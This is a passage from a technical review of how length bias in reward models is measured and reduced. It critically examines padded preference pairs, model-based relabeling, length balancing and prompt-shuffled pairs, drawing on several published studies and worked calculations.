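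Real reward models fall between the columns because they measure quality imperfectly. Where their estimate is poor, length still helps predict the label, so the natural pairs and the ties partly conflict and the coefficient settles above zero. The same happens if annotators like long answers for their own sake, because the ties then contradict their preferences. The number of ties a developer needs therefore depends on how well the reward model can judge content, which is hard to know in advance.

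### Padding the rejected response

An advantage of Bharadwaj and colleagues' design is that the padded pair keeps the original pair's label. If a person preferred one response to another, adding empty text to the rejected one should not change that preference. The label is right whether padding is harmless or harmful, so the developer doesn't have to decide which it is. It is often still right when a careless rewrite adds a fact or two to the rejected response, because the chosen response may still be better, whereas a tie label is wrong if the padding contains anything useful.

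But the two responses differ in content as well as length, so the reward model can rank them correctly by content alone. In the example with quality, recognizing the better response adds $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ points to the reward difference, and at $b = 0$ the gradient on the length coefficient is $\sigma(-1.10) = 0.25$. It would be 0.50 if the padded version had lost to its own original. The reward model therefore learns less about length from such a pair the better it already judges content.

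If a developer takes equal-length pairs labeled by the same annotators and pads the rejected responses, the longer response again loses every comparison, so the length coefficient again doesn't settle at zero. When these pairs make up one sixth of the data, the fitted coefficient is about −0.38, which is still a preference for brevity, though a weaker one than with ordinary padded losers.

The two responses can fairly be assumed to be equally long before padding in this case. Bharadwaj and colleagues pad only pairs in which neither response shows the bias, and they count the longer response as the biased one. Taken literally, this rule leaves only pairs of equal length, though they may have applied it more loosely to find the 1,000 examples they used for length.

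A developer could avoid the one-sidedness by padding the chosen response as often as the rejected one and keeping the original label in both cases. The longer response would then be preferred in half of the added pairs, so length would not predict the label in them. The pairs with a padded chosen response would also teach the reward model that a good answer is still better than a bad one when it is wordy.

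This is close to the standard that Fein and colleagues set for an unbiased reward model. They require a correct answer to beat an incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long, but they do not require the model to ignore length altogether. The newer reward models that failed their test were trained on data that developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can produce the opposite bias, in which a concise wrong answer beats a verbose right one. The curated data may not have contained padded losers, but a training set in which the longer response always loses would push a model toward the same bias.

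### Taking the label from a reward model

Kim and colleagues make the two responses about equally long before choosing a winner. If the reference model preferred A only because it was longer, cutting A to B's length should reveal this, and the corrected label should reflect content.

Kim and colleagues first delete the dataset's own preference labels and score every pair again with the reference model. For each pair of responses, A and B, they rewrite A several times at B's length and B several times at A's length, and count how often the model's preference flips. A pair counts as length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flip, which was true of 47% of pairs. They keep only the comparisons that flipped, and label each one with the reference model's preference after the rewrite.

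No person checks that label, so the reference model's other errors go into the training data. It's unclear how accurate that model was. Kim and colleagues call it OpenLLaMA-3B, which elsewhere in their paper is a language model without preference training, but they may have meant the reward model built on it, which they also use.

The corrected label may not be free of length bias either. Because the length bins are so wide, A could end up with 110 tokens while B has 195. A reference model that favors longer responses could then switch to B because B is now longer.

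Cutting a response can also remove content. To shorten a response from 300 tokens to 90, GPT-4o-mini has to drop 70% of the text, and few answers contain that much filler. If B beats the shortened A, B may be the better 90-token answer, and the label is right for that pair. But that doesn't show B is better than the full A. Kim and colleagues rank the full A below B because they assume that A and its shortened version are equally good.

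Keeping only the flips also makes the data one-sided. When the shortened A still beats B, that is good evidence that A won on content, but the training set excludes the comparison. The response that the reference model first preferred therefore loses in every relabeled pair. If those responses tended to be more detailed, the reward model could learn to penalize detail.

The length-fixed pairs should help against this, since they reward A for content that its rewritten version lacks. That depends on the rewrite being worse. Kim and colleagues use five kinds of edit, and only one, removing necessary details, is designed to make a response less useful. Swapping facts usually does so too. In their sample about the musician, the fourth album becomes the fifth and the 1970s become the 1980s. But the prompt for elaboration asks for relevant examples, and the elaborated sample names a hit song for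 each of the two albums, both of which are on the albums named. The training label still ranks the original above this more informative version, so the pair trains the reward model to do the opposite of what was intended.

In the worked example, both kinds of pair have $A \approx 0$, so the length coefficient hardly appears in their loss. If a developer mixed them with natural pairs in the length-only case, the coefficient would stay near 0.41. These pairs can only help indirectly, by training the reward model to score responses by content when length is no guide. Kim and colleagues fine-tune on about 412,000 of these comparisons and no natural pairs.

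They also use a different loss, with a margin of 0.5:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; 0.5 - r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Once the winner leads by half a point, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. Labeling the padded response as the loser would therefore lower the length score only to −0.5. Labeling the pair a tie would be less useful, because applying the loss in both directions gives the same total for every score difference between −0.5 and 0.5, so a length preference of 0.41 would go uncorrected. Kim and colleagues leave ties out of training.

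### When padding should lose

The case for a tie rests on the view that length is not part of quality. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on attributes such as factuality and relevance, and they treat length as merely accompanying them. Kim and colleagues imply much the same in their rules for diagnosing bias. When two responses have equally good content, they count a win for the longer one as length bias and a win for the shorter one as implausible.

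If two answers tell a user the same thing and one takes twice as long to read, most users would want the shorter one. A reward model that scores them equally leaves the choice to chance. In best-of-N sampling, even a slight preference for the shorter of two similar candidates would help.

Human judgments support a mild preference for the unpadded response. In the 89 length pairs where raters recruited by Bharadwaj and colleagues had a clear preference, they chose the lengthened version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1% of pairs.

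A developer can build that into the label by setting $q$ between zero and one half. With $q = 0.337$, the loss is lowest when the padded version scores $\ln(0.337/0.663) \approx -0.68$ relative to the original. If the other 11 pairs, on which the raters tied or split, count as half a win for each version, the target is 0.355 and the loss is lowest at −0.60. Either target keeps some preference for brevity and, unlike a plain losing label, limits how far apart the two scores are pushed. The raters agreed rather poorly with one another, so the exact figure is not very reliable. More padding also burdens the reader more, but a single target treats sixteen extra tokens the same as three hundred.

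Mistakes in the padding are a reason to prefer the tie label. If a rewriter accidentally adds a useful fact to one response in ten, a losing label trains the reward model to penalize that fact, whereas a tie trains it to give the fact no credit. At the coefficient of −0.85 from the earlier example, a longer response would need to score 0.85 points higher on content just to match a shorter one, and a policy trained on such scores might well leave out explanations that its users need.

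Srivastava and colleagues raise a similar objection to ties on rewritten text, since a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. They compared three sources of tied pairs: paraphrases, rejected answers rewritten to match the content of the chosen ones, and answers paired with a prompt that neither addresses. All three did better than training without ties. The content-matched rewrites scored highest on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's rankings survive changes that preserve meaning, and the mismatched prompts scored highest on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. None of these pairs varied length alone, so the result only indirectly supports tying padded pairs. Ties also don't always affect length. When Liu and colleagues removed their mismatched-prompt ties, the trained policy's average response went from 1,723 characters to 1,722.

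The right label also depends on the kind of padding. If a script inserts stock phrases from a fixed list, the developer knows the reader gains nothing, so the padded version can reasonably lose. Repetition can be slightly useful, so a tie suits it better. A tie is also safer when a language model has written the padding freely and nobody has read it. Neither rule works for statements of confidence, such as hedges, because their right label depends on whether the answer is correct.

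## What padded pairs change in the reward model

Training on padded pairs makes a reward model less likely to prefer the longer response. The share of test pairs in which the reward model chose the longer response fell by 15 percentage points in one experiment and by 24 in another, which used a different test. It is less clear whether the reward models also improved at recognizing the better response.

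Kim and colleagues trained on about 412,000 comparisons, while Bharadwaj and colleagues used 1,000 pairs with padded responses.

### Counting preference flips

Before training, Kim and colleagues ran the preference-flip test described earlier. A pair's flip ratio is the share of its comparisons with rewrites in which the reference model's ranking reversed, and a ratio above 0.5 counts as length-biased. Their data shrank and grew as follows:

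| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Sampled preference pairs | 50,000 |
| Edited comparisons made from them | about 945,000 |
| Pairs that went through the flip test | 49,861 |
| Pairs with a flip ratio above 0.5 | 23,651 (47.43%) |
| Flipped comparisons kept for training | 198,778 |
| Length-fixed comparisons added | 213,699 |
| Training comparisons after removing duplicates | 412,286 |

These figures imply about 9.5 length-changing rewrites per pair. In the length-biased pairs, about 8.4 of those caused a flip. The flip ratios cluster near 0 and 1, so the choice of 0.5 as the cutoff matters little. Some of that clustering results from comparing every rewrite of A with the same B.

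Kim and colleagues sampled only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so the 47.43% does not mean that length decides almost half of all comparisons. A sample that included pairs of similar length, or pairs won by the shorter response, would probably contain fewer length-biased cases.

Some flips may come from changes in wording rather than length. GPT-4o-mini also changes the wording when it changes the length, and new wording alone can move a reward model's score. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in 26 existing reward models. They compared each model's confidence before and after an edit, where confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins. On chat questions, replacing key words with synonyms significantly lowered confidence in 20 of the 26.

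Kim and colleagues could have estimated how often rewriting alone flips a ranking by rewriting responses at their original length and counting the flips. Only flips beyond that number would be evidence of length bias. Without this baseline, 47.43% is best read as the share of these pairs whose ranking flips when responses are rewritten. Length is probably part of the cause, but they did not measure how much it contributes.

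Zang and colleagues also tested a length extension, which expands responses into more detailed and structured versions. It significantly lowered the confidence of only 4 of the 26 models and raised the average confidence of 13. The effect varied widely across reward models, with effect sizes (the average loss of confidence divided by its standard deviation) from −0.38 to 0.77.

The length extension appears to lengthen both responses, so it tests whether a reward model can still pick the better of two long answers, rather than directly measuring length bias. It also adds detail, so it is a poor substitute for padding.

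### When users preferred the shorter response

For their main test of the trained reward models, Kim and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. They selected pairs in which the user preferred the shorter answer and the two answers were at least two length bins apart. A reward model counted as correct if it scored the shorter answer higher.

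Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model in two ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, which uses fewer computing resources. The researchers also fully fine-tuned the underlying language model, which had never had reward training.

The table includes two general tests of reward models. In RewardBench, the model picks the better of two responses, so guessing scores 50%. In RewardBench 2, it picks the best of four, so guessing scores 25%.

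| Reward model | Accuracy when users preferred the shorter answer | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 24.9% | 48.6% | 29.3% |
| Existing model after full fine-tuning | 49.3% | 50.6% | 27.6% |
| Existing model after low-rank fine-tuning | 24.8% | 49.7% | 28.8% |
| Language model after full fine-tuning | 50.8% | 48.6% | 27.8% |

Full fine-tuning raised the reward model's score on these pairs from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is a large gain but only reaches about the level of chance. The shorter answer is the correct one in every pair, so a model that always picks the longer answer scores 0%, and one that always picks the shorter answer scores 100%. The existing model picked the longer answer about three times in four, and the fine-tuned model did so about half the time.

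This is good evidence that the reward model stopped following length, but it doesn't show that the model learned to find the better answer. To test that, Kim and colleagues would also need its accuracy on pairs in which users preferred the longer answer. If that accuracy stayed well above 50%, the reward model would be using something other than length. If it also ended up near 50%, fine-tuning would have removed a misleading cue without teaching the model another way to identify the better answer.

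The RewardBench categories look more like the second case:

| RewardBench category | Before | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Chat Hard | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |

All four categories ended within three points of 50%. The existing model was good at Chat and worse than chance at Safety, where the right answer is often a short refusal. A model that relies heavily on length should show this pattern, because length helps in Chat and hurts in Safety. Without the length cue, both scores move toward chance and the average barely changes.

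Kim and colleagues describe the new scores as more balanced and conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance. The scores are more balanced, but random guessing would also produce balanced scores. The average held up, but at 48.6% it was close to chance and had little room to fall. Results also varied between training runs, with the Chat score ranging from 45.3% to 52.5% over three runs.

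RewardBench 2 gives some evidence that the reward model did learn about content. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from 36.4% to 46.1%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. This makes sense because some of the length-fixed pairs differ only in their facts. Over the same training, accuracy fell from 35.0% to 24.4% on math and from 27.5% to 19.7% on following precise instructions.

The overall RewardBench 2 score probably fell slightly, from 29.3% to 27.6%. Kim and colleagues report an average of 25.0% for the existing model, which would make 27.6% an improvement, but its five category scores average 29.3%, the figure in the table above. The reported averages for the other models match their category scores.

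### Why full fine-tuning may have erased too much

The two fully fine-tuned models scored 49.3% and 50.8% on the Chatbot Arena pairs, although only one had already learned from human preferences. This suggests that the edited comparisons overwrote much of what the existing reward model had learned, including its length preference. Kim and colleagues used no ordinary preference pairs in this stage, so nothing in the training data would have preserved what it had learned earlier.

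*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) reports a similar loss with extra training pairs built from a reward model's own mistakes. The original reward model had an accuracy of 68.75% on ordinary test pairs. Fine-tuning it on the extra pairs alone reduced this to 51.51%, and adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations raised it only to 52.32%. A new reward model trained on the original and extra pairs together reached 67.01%.

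The added pairs were not padded pairs in the usual sense, and the test set had only 512 examples. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest mixing added pairs with ordinary ones as a precaution.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, low-rank fine-tuning preserved the Chat score, at 73.2%, but did not change the length bias. They attribute this to the limits of updating only part of the model and note that the layer producing the final score stayed frozen.

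The low-rank method alone can't be the explanation, because Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced length bias with matrices of the same size. The difference may be due to their training pairs, in which the padded response always loses, so training on them directly counters a preference for length. A small update can fit Kim and colleagues' equal-length pairs without changing that preference.

### Skew and miscalibration

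Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures that separate a general preference for padding from disagreement with people. Let $\Delta_i$ be the padded version's score minus the original's in pair $i$. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most human raters preferred the padded version and 0 if most preferred the original. Then

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

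Skew is how often the reward model prefers the padded version. Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

A reward model can have the right skew and still choose the wrong response in many pairs. Suppose people prefer the padded version in 30 of 90 pairs, and the reward model prefers it in 30 other pairs. Both skews are 33%, but the reward model disagrees with people on 60 pairs, for a miscalibration of 67%.

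The human judgments came from people in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each study had 300 participants, who could each judge up to three pairs. They chose the better response or a tie, and had to explain their choice in writing. The majority vote decided the label.

Vagueness is one of the other four biases in the study. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research. This affects how to read the averages below, because vagueness showed the largest improvement and the judges knew what the study was about.

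They then fine-tuned four existing reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs with a padded rejected response. The results for length, averaged over the four models, were:

| Measure | Before | Change after training | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length skew (33.7% for people) | 60.1% | −15.2 points | −29.7 to −0.7 |
| Length miscalibration | not stated as a number | −3.4 points | −17.8 to 11.0 |

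Skew fell to about 45%, which closed a little over half of the gap between the reward models and people. The interval is wide but excludes zero. Miscalibration fell much less, by 3.4 points, and its interval includes both a substantial improvement and a substantial worsening, so the fall could be noise.

Even at face value, a fall of 3.4 points doesn't suggest better judgment. Suppose the reward models had switched from the padded version to the original in a random 15.2% of pairs. People preferred the original in 66.3% of pairs and the padded version in 33.7%, so about two thirds of the switches would remove a disagreement and the rest would create one. The expected change in miscalibration is

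$$-15.2 \times (0.663 - 0.337) \approx -5.0 \text{ points}$$

The observed improvement of 3.4 was smaller than the 5.0 expected from random switching. There were too few test pairs for that difference to mean anything, but there is no sign that the reward models learned *which* of the longer versions people disliked. They learned to favor longer versions less often, which was still a change in the right direction because people usually preferred the shorter version.

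Averaged over all five biases, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. These averages are poor measures of the effect of padding. Length contributed only 0.7 points of the 6.9-point average improvement in miscalibration. Miscalibration fell by 22.7 points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon, and it rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, where training overcorrected.

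RewardBench scores stayed almost constant, so training on 1,000 pairs did not cause the damage that seems to have occurred in Kim and colleagues' experiment. This is useful for a developer who wants to adjust an already good reward model with little data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, so their results don't show whether a skew of 45% instead of 60% would make responses shorter. Some evidence suggests that tests like these predict how a policy will turn out. Zang and colleagues trained two policies with each of ten reward models, one under normal conditions and one with edited prompts and altered response styles. The more a reward model's confidence had fallen in their tests, the worse the policy trained under altered conditions did against the normal one, with a rank correlation of −0.881. However, they had chosen five low-risk and five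 high-risk reward models, which tends to make a correlation look stronger, and the altered conditions changed much besides length.

### Letting the reward model supply the pairs

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided in advance that length was the problem and wrote pairs to correct it. Pathmanathan and Huang instead searched for responses that a particular reward model scored wrongly, whatever the reason.

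To find a good response with a low score, they start with a policy trained to write preferred responses. At each step, it proposes its five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the text so far with each of the five, and the search favors the token with the lowest score:

$$y_i = \arg\min_{v \,\in\, \text{top 5}} \; r\big(x, [y_{<i}, v]\big)$$

A second term, omitted here, is meant to keep the text fluent. Pathmanathan and Huang reverse the process to find bad responses with high scores. They train a policy on preference pairs with swapped labels and favor the token with the highest score.

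In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The preferred answer, which suggests glitter and confetti, scored 3.2, and the rejected answer, which suggests cat litter, scored 0.7. The search produced a long, rambling refusal that scored −3.6. The refusal is harmless, so Pathmanathan and Huang count its low score as a failure. A training pair built from this failure would rank the refusal above the cat litter answer.

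They ran the search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work had found that such pairs influence a reward model most. As described, the method adds only responses that reverse a ranking to the new training set. The reported sizes don't quite fit this. One dataset grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, or two new pairs for every pair selected. Either every search succeeded or the count includes responses that the filter should have removed.

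To test the retrained reward models, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama-3 70B make the preferred responses wordier, or capitalize, repeat or misspell harmful words in them. They then measured how much less often the models scored the preferred response above the rejected one after the edit. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than ordinary reward models or models trained with Liu and colleagues' method, although they did slightly worse on capitalization.

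The wordiness test lengthens the preferred response, so a bias toward length would raise a reward model's accuracy. A loss of accuracy means that lengthening lowered the score, so it isn't evidence of length bias, though it is easy to mistake for it. In Pathmanathan and Huang's example, the edit lowered a response's score from 4.6 to −15.4, but raised it from 3.8 to 4.5 under the retrained model. The edit also does more than add length, because much of the edited text restates the user's question in elaborate language.

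A reward model that severely penalizes wordiness could rank a bad short answer above a good long one, and a developer who added only pairs in which the padded answer loses would make that worse. Searching for the model's actual errors can show whether it needs to penalize wordiness more or less.

### How many pairs it takes

Bharadwaj and colleagues' 1,000 length pairs were a small addition to the roughly 80,000 pairs their reward models had originally trained on. They also tried a mixture of 500 length pairs, 500 jargon pairs and 500 vagueness pairs. Length skew fell to 45.2%, almost exactly the same level as with 1,000 length pairs alone, and performance on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. Five hundred length pairs may therefore be enough for this effect, unless the jargon and vagueness pairs also helped.

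A few hundred pairs can also create a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every example containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs that differed only in formatting and in which the formatted version won. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on 200 pairs per format, which also differed only in formatting. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version half the time.

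| Biased pairs added, as a share of the base data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested alone | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before Zhang and colleagues removed the formatted examples, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. This was enough to raise the win rate of bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%. For lists, most of the effect appeared at the smallest dose, about 100 pairs.

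Making 0.70% of the training data padded pairs would not remove a length bias as easily. The base data contained no bold text or lists, so it gave the reward model no information about their value, and nothing in it counteracted the added pairs. Length, however, varies in nearly every natural pair. In the earlier example of a reward model whose only input is length, making 0.70% of the training data pairs in which the padded response loses would lower the length coefficient only from 0.41 to 0.39.

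Real reward models can also score responses on content, so they may need fewer padded pairs than that example suggests. The order of training matters too. Bharadwaj and colleagues added their pairs in a separate, final stage that contained no natural pairs. A thousand padded pairs would probably have less effect if a developer mixed them into the original 80,000.

Padded pairs are worth checking carefully for accidental patterns, because a few hundred could be enough to introduce a new bias. If a rewriter tends to use bullet points when it lengthens a response, and the padded response always loses, the reward model could learn to penalize bullet points.

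### Whether one kind of padding teaches another

A reward model trained on responses padded with filler might learn that extra words add no value, or it might learn only to penalize phrases such as "it is important to note". The difference matters because a policy can add length in many ways, and a developer can't include all of them in the training data.

There is little evidence on what padded pairs change in the reward model. Kim and colleagues trained on six kinds of length edit together and did not report results for each kind. The reward model's length preference also disappeared on Chatbot Arena answers, which came from ordinary chatbots and which GPT-4o-mini had not edited, so there was some carry-over to unedited text. But the preference would have disappeared on any kind of text if fine-tuning had erased most of what the reward model had learned.

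In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote the padding for both the training data and the test, following the same instruction. The test questions were new, but the training data probably contained the same style of padding.

Pathmanathan and Huang come closest to testing whether the benefit carries over to new edits, since they did not write their training pairs to match the four test edits. Retraining still made the reward models more stable on average. However, the search had turned up some wordy, misspelled and oddly capitalized responses, so the training data partly resembled the test edits.

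Results for other biases give little reason to expect that training against one bias will broadly reduce others. Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model before and after its developers trained it against several biases, but not formatting. The win rate for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

A developer could test this directly with fairly little compute. They could train one reward model on pairs padded only with filler and another on pairs padded only with repetition, then test both on filler, repetition and general caveats. If the first model stopped rewarding filler but still gave higher scores to answers that restate their conclusion, a policy trained on it could learn to end every answer with a summary.

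## Balancing length with responses that already exist

Rewriting a response always risks changing its content. Developers can avoid that risk by selecting, weighting or recombining the long and short responses already in a preference dataset so that length no longer predicts which response is preferred.

### Matching and balancing

Length-matched sampling keeps only pairs of responses that are about equally long. Length balancing also allows pairs whose responses differ in length, as long as the longer response is preferred about as often as the shorter one.

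Suppose a dataset contains ten pairs. Subtracting the rejected response's length from the chosen one's gives these gaps, in tokens:

$$+120,\; +85,\; +62,\; +41,\; +24,\; +8,\; -3,\; -27,\; -44,\; -90$$

The longer response won in six of the ten pairs. Matching lengths to within 10 tokens keeps only two pairs, those at +8 and −3. The developer can instead balance the data by sorting the pairs into 10-token bins by the size of their gaps, then keeping a pair only if its bin contains another with a gap of the opposite sign. This keeps six pairs: +41 with −44, +24 with −27, and +8 with −3. The gaps of +85 and −90 would nearly cancel, but they fall into different bins, so the developer discards both pairs.

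Reweighting keeps all ten pairs. Counting each pair that the longer response won 0.83 times and each of the others 1.25 times gives the two groups equal total weight, and the effective sample size is still about 9.6 pairs. But the length difference is larger on average in the pairs that the longer response won, so the winning responses are still 7.8 tokens longer on average, down from 17.6.

Both matching and binning discard the pair at −90, in which the winning response was 90 tokens shorter. This is a drawback, because such pairs are the best evidence in natural data that annotators don't simply want more text.

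Matching real responses by length can leave few comparisons. *reWordBench* (2025) uses matching for testing rather than training, to check that a new reward model's advantage did not come from picking longer outputs. It kept only pairs of non-identical outputs whose lengths differed by at most 3 tokens, which left 100 to 250 comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on 2,985 prompts. If *reWordBench* started with as many, it kept less than a tenth of them. The new reward model in *reWordBench* won 58%, 57% and 52% of the matched comparisons in three settings. The margin of error is 6 to 10 points, so the 52% could easily be a tie.

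### What balancing did to reward models

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried balancing on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. They sorted pairs by length difference into bins 10 tokens wide, then dropped pairs from each bin until the longer response won as often as the shorter one. If the longer response wins a share $p$ of all pairs, this keeps at most $2(1-p)$ of the data, so they dropped at least 11% of WebGPT, 19% of Stack and 26% of RLCD.

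They tried two other changes to the data. Confidence-based truncation kept about half of the pairs, mainly those on which an earlier reward model's confidence had stayed low. Random pairing added 25% more pairs. Each new pair set a prompt's own rejected response against a chosen response from a different prompt, and the rejected response was labeled the winner. Chosen responses tend to be longer, so the longer response was probably labeled the loser in most of these added pairs.

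Each cell gives accuracy on evaluation pairs, then the correlation of reward with length among responses to one prompt:

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length balancing | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Confidence-based truncation | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

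Balancing removed the correlation between reward and length on two datasets but lowered accuracy on all three. Some of that loss is no cause for concern, because if the evaluation pairs favor longer responses as the datasets do, a reward model that stops using length will lose accuracy even when it judges content as well as before. The loss is more worrying on WebGPT, where the balanced model did worse than a rule that always picks the longer response (55.7%) and barely better than chance. Without length, it seems to have had almost no basis for choosing between responses. On Stack, the balanced model still got 61.9% right with almost no correlation between reward and length, so it must have learned something about content.

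On RLCD, the length correlation barely changed, probably because balancing the totals does not balance the few easy pairs that dominate training. Singhal and colleagues removed the large group of pairs on which the reward model's confidence stayed near zero, and the small set that remained still produced the same length pattern.

Equal totals can also hide opposite preferences in different parts of a dataset. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on harmlessness data, where a short refusal is often the right answer, and its rewards had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Suppose a developer mixes equal amounts of general advice, where the longer response wins 70% of pairs, and risky requests, where it wins 30%. The longer response wins exactly half of all pairs, so balancing the dataset as a whole would change nothing. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of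 prompt could still learn to score longer responses 0.85 points higher on general advice and 0.85 points lower on risky requests. Balancing within each kind of prompt would fix this, but it would discard more data.

Random pairing was the only change that lowered the correlation on every dataset without reducing accuracy. It did not target length, and it left correlations of about 0.4.

### When balanced data penalize length

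Longer responses may win more often because they are better. Balancing treats that as bias too. In the earlier example, the longer response was better in 70% of pairs, and annotators picked the better response 75% of the time without caring about length. To balance 100 such pairs, a developer drops a third of those that the longer response won:

| | Longer response won | Shorter response won |
|---|---|---|
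| Longer response is better | 52.5, cut to 35 | 17.5 |
| Longer response is worse | 7.5, cut to 5 | 22.5 |

After balancing, a better and longer response wins by 2 to 1, whereas a better and shorter one wins by 4.5 to 1. With a quality coefficient $a$ and a length coefficient $b$, as before, the reward model that fits these odds has

$$a + b = \ln 2, \qquad a - b = \ln 4.5, \qquad\text{so}\quad a \approx 1.10,\; b \approx -0.41$$

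Discarding pairs until the longer response wins exactly half of them lowers the reward model's length coefficient by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of pairs the longer response won before the cut. If $p$ was 0.6 and the annotators ignored length, the model learns to penalize length by 0.41 points. The coefficient ends at zero only if the annotators' preference for length, rather than better content in the longer responses, explains the whole imbalance.

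*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* similarly argues that earlier length corrections made reward models less accurate because they neglected the legitimate influence of length on human preferences.

Matching does not create this penalty. When two responses are equally long, the length coefficient $b$ drops out of the loss, so the reward model can learn the right value of $a$, but $b$ stays unchanged. Learning how to score an answer that grows from 50 words to 100 without adding information requires pairs with the same content at two lengths. Padding creates such pairs, whereas matched pairs differ only in content and balanced pairs usually differ in both content and length.

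### Selecting pairs from a policy's own samples

A developer has more choice when a policy writes the responses, since each prompt can have several candidates. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use a policy that has already gone through DPO as its own reward model. They score a response by how much more probable it became during that training:

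$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The policy generates several responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen response, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected response, and the policy trains on these pairs in another round of DPO. Without a correction for length, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

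To remove that gap, Chen and colleagues subtract $\alpha$ points per character before they rank the responses. They use random search to search for the $\alpha$ that brings the average gap closest to zero. At $\alpha = 0.023$, the average gap was −21 characters. The search takes little compute because each new value only requires re-ranking responses that are already scored. The method keeps every prompt, since any value of $\alpha$ still gives one chosen and one rejected response per prompt.

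An average gap near zero does not guarantee balance. If the longer response wins nine pairs by 100 characters each and loses one by 900, the average gap is zero, but the longer response still wins 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that the whole distribution of gaps became more even, so their data were probably not this lopsided.

The subtraction also changes the labels. At 0.023 points per character, 1,000 extra characters lower a response's score by 23 points, and some responses will lose only because they are longer. Chen and colleagues choose $\alpha$ to equalize length and do not check whether the new winner is the better answer. They do mix in pairs from the original preference dataset, where the length gaps were already nearly symmetric.

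### Pairing responses with other prompts

Another approach starts from the observation that reward models often make little use of the prompt. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaced every prompt in a test set with the words "empty prompt." Six reward models still picked the response people preferred in 58% to 65% of pairs, about as often as with the real prompts, and they made the same choice as before at least 88% of the time. Nobody can judge whether an answer is relevant without seeing the question, so the models must have relied on features of the responses. Length was probably one of them, since the preferred response was the longer one in 59.8% of the pairs.

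Liu and colleagues built RRM to make the prompt matter. They combine prompts with responses from other pairs and label the results by three rules:

- If both responses were written for the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one was, it wins, even if it lost its original pair.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie.

For each original pair, the method draws two other pairs at random, which supply four off-topic responses. Each of the two on-topic responses is labeled better than each of the four off-topic ones, which makes eight new pairs. The four off-topic responses also form six pairs among themselves, all labeled as ties.

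A two-sentence answer about boiling an egg therefore beats a page about tax law when the question is about eggs, and loses to it when the question is about taxes. Over the whole dataset, every response wins four of these new pairs and loses four, so being long is no advantage in them. If the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs and half of the eight new ones, its overall share is

$$\frac{0.60 + 8 \times 0.50}{9} \approx 51\%$$

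Adding fourteen pairs for each of the 700,000 originals would make 9.8 million new pairs. Liu and colleagues ran a first reward model on a random half of these and used the filter described earlier to keep the ones it predicted badly, roughly a third. With the original pairs, this gave 2.4 million training examples. The filter probably pushed the data a little further against length, because a reward model biased toward length will make most of its mistakes on pairs where a short on-topic response should beat a long off-topic one. In the final data, the chosen responses were on average slightly shorter than the rejected ones.

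Their reward model reads both responses together and names the better one, instead of scoring each separately. Its accuracy on RewardBench changed as follows:

| RewardBench category | Original pairs only | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

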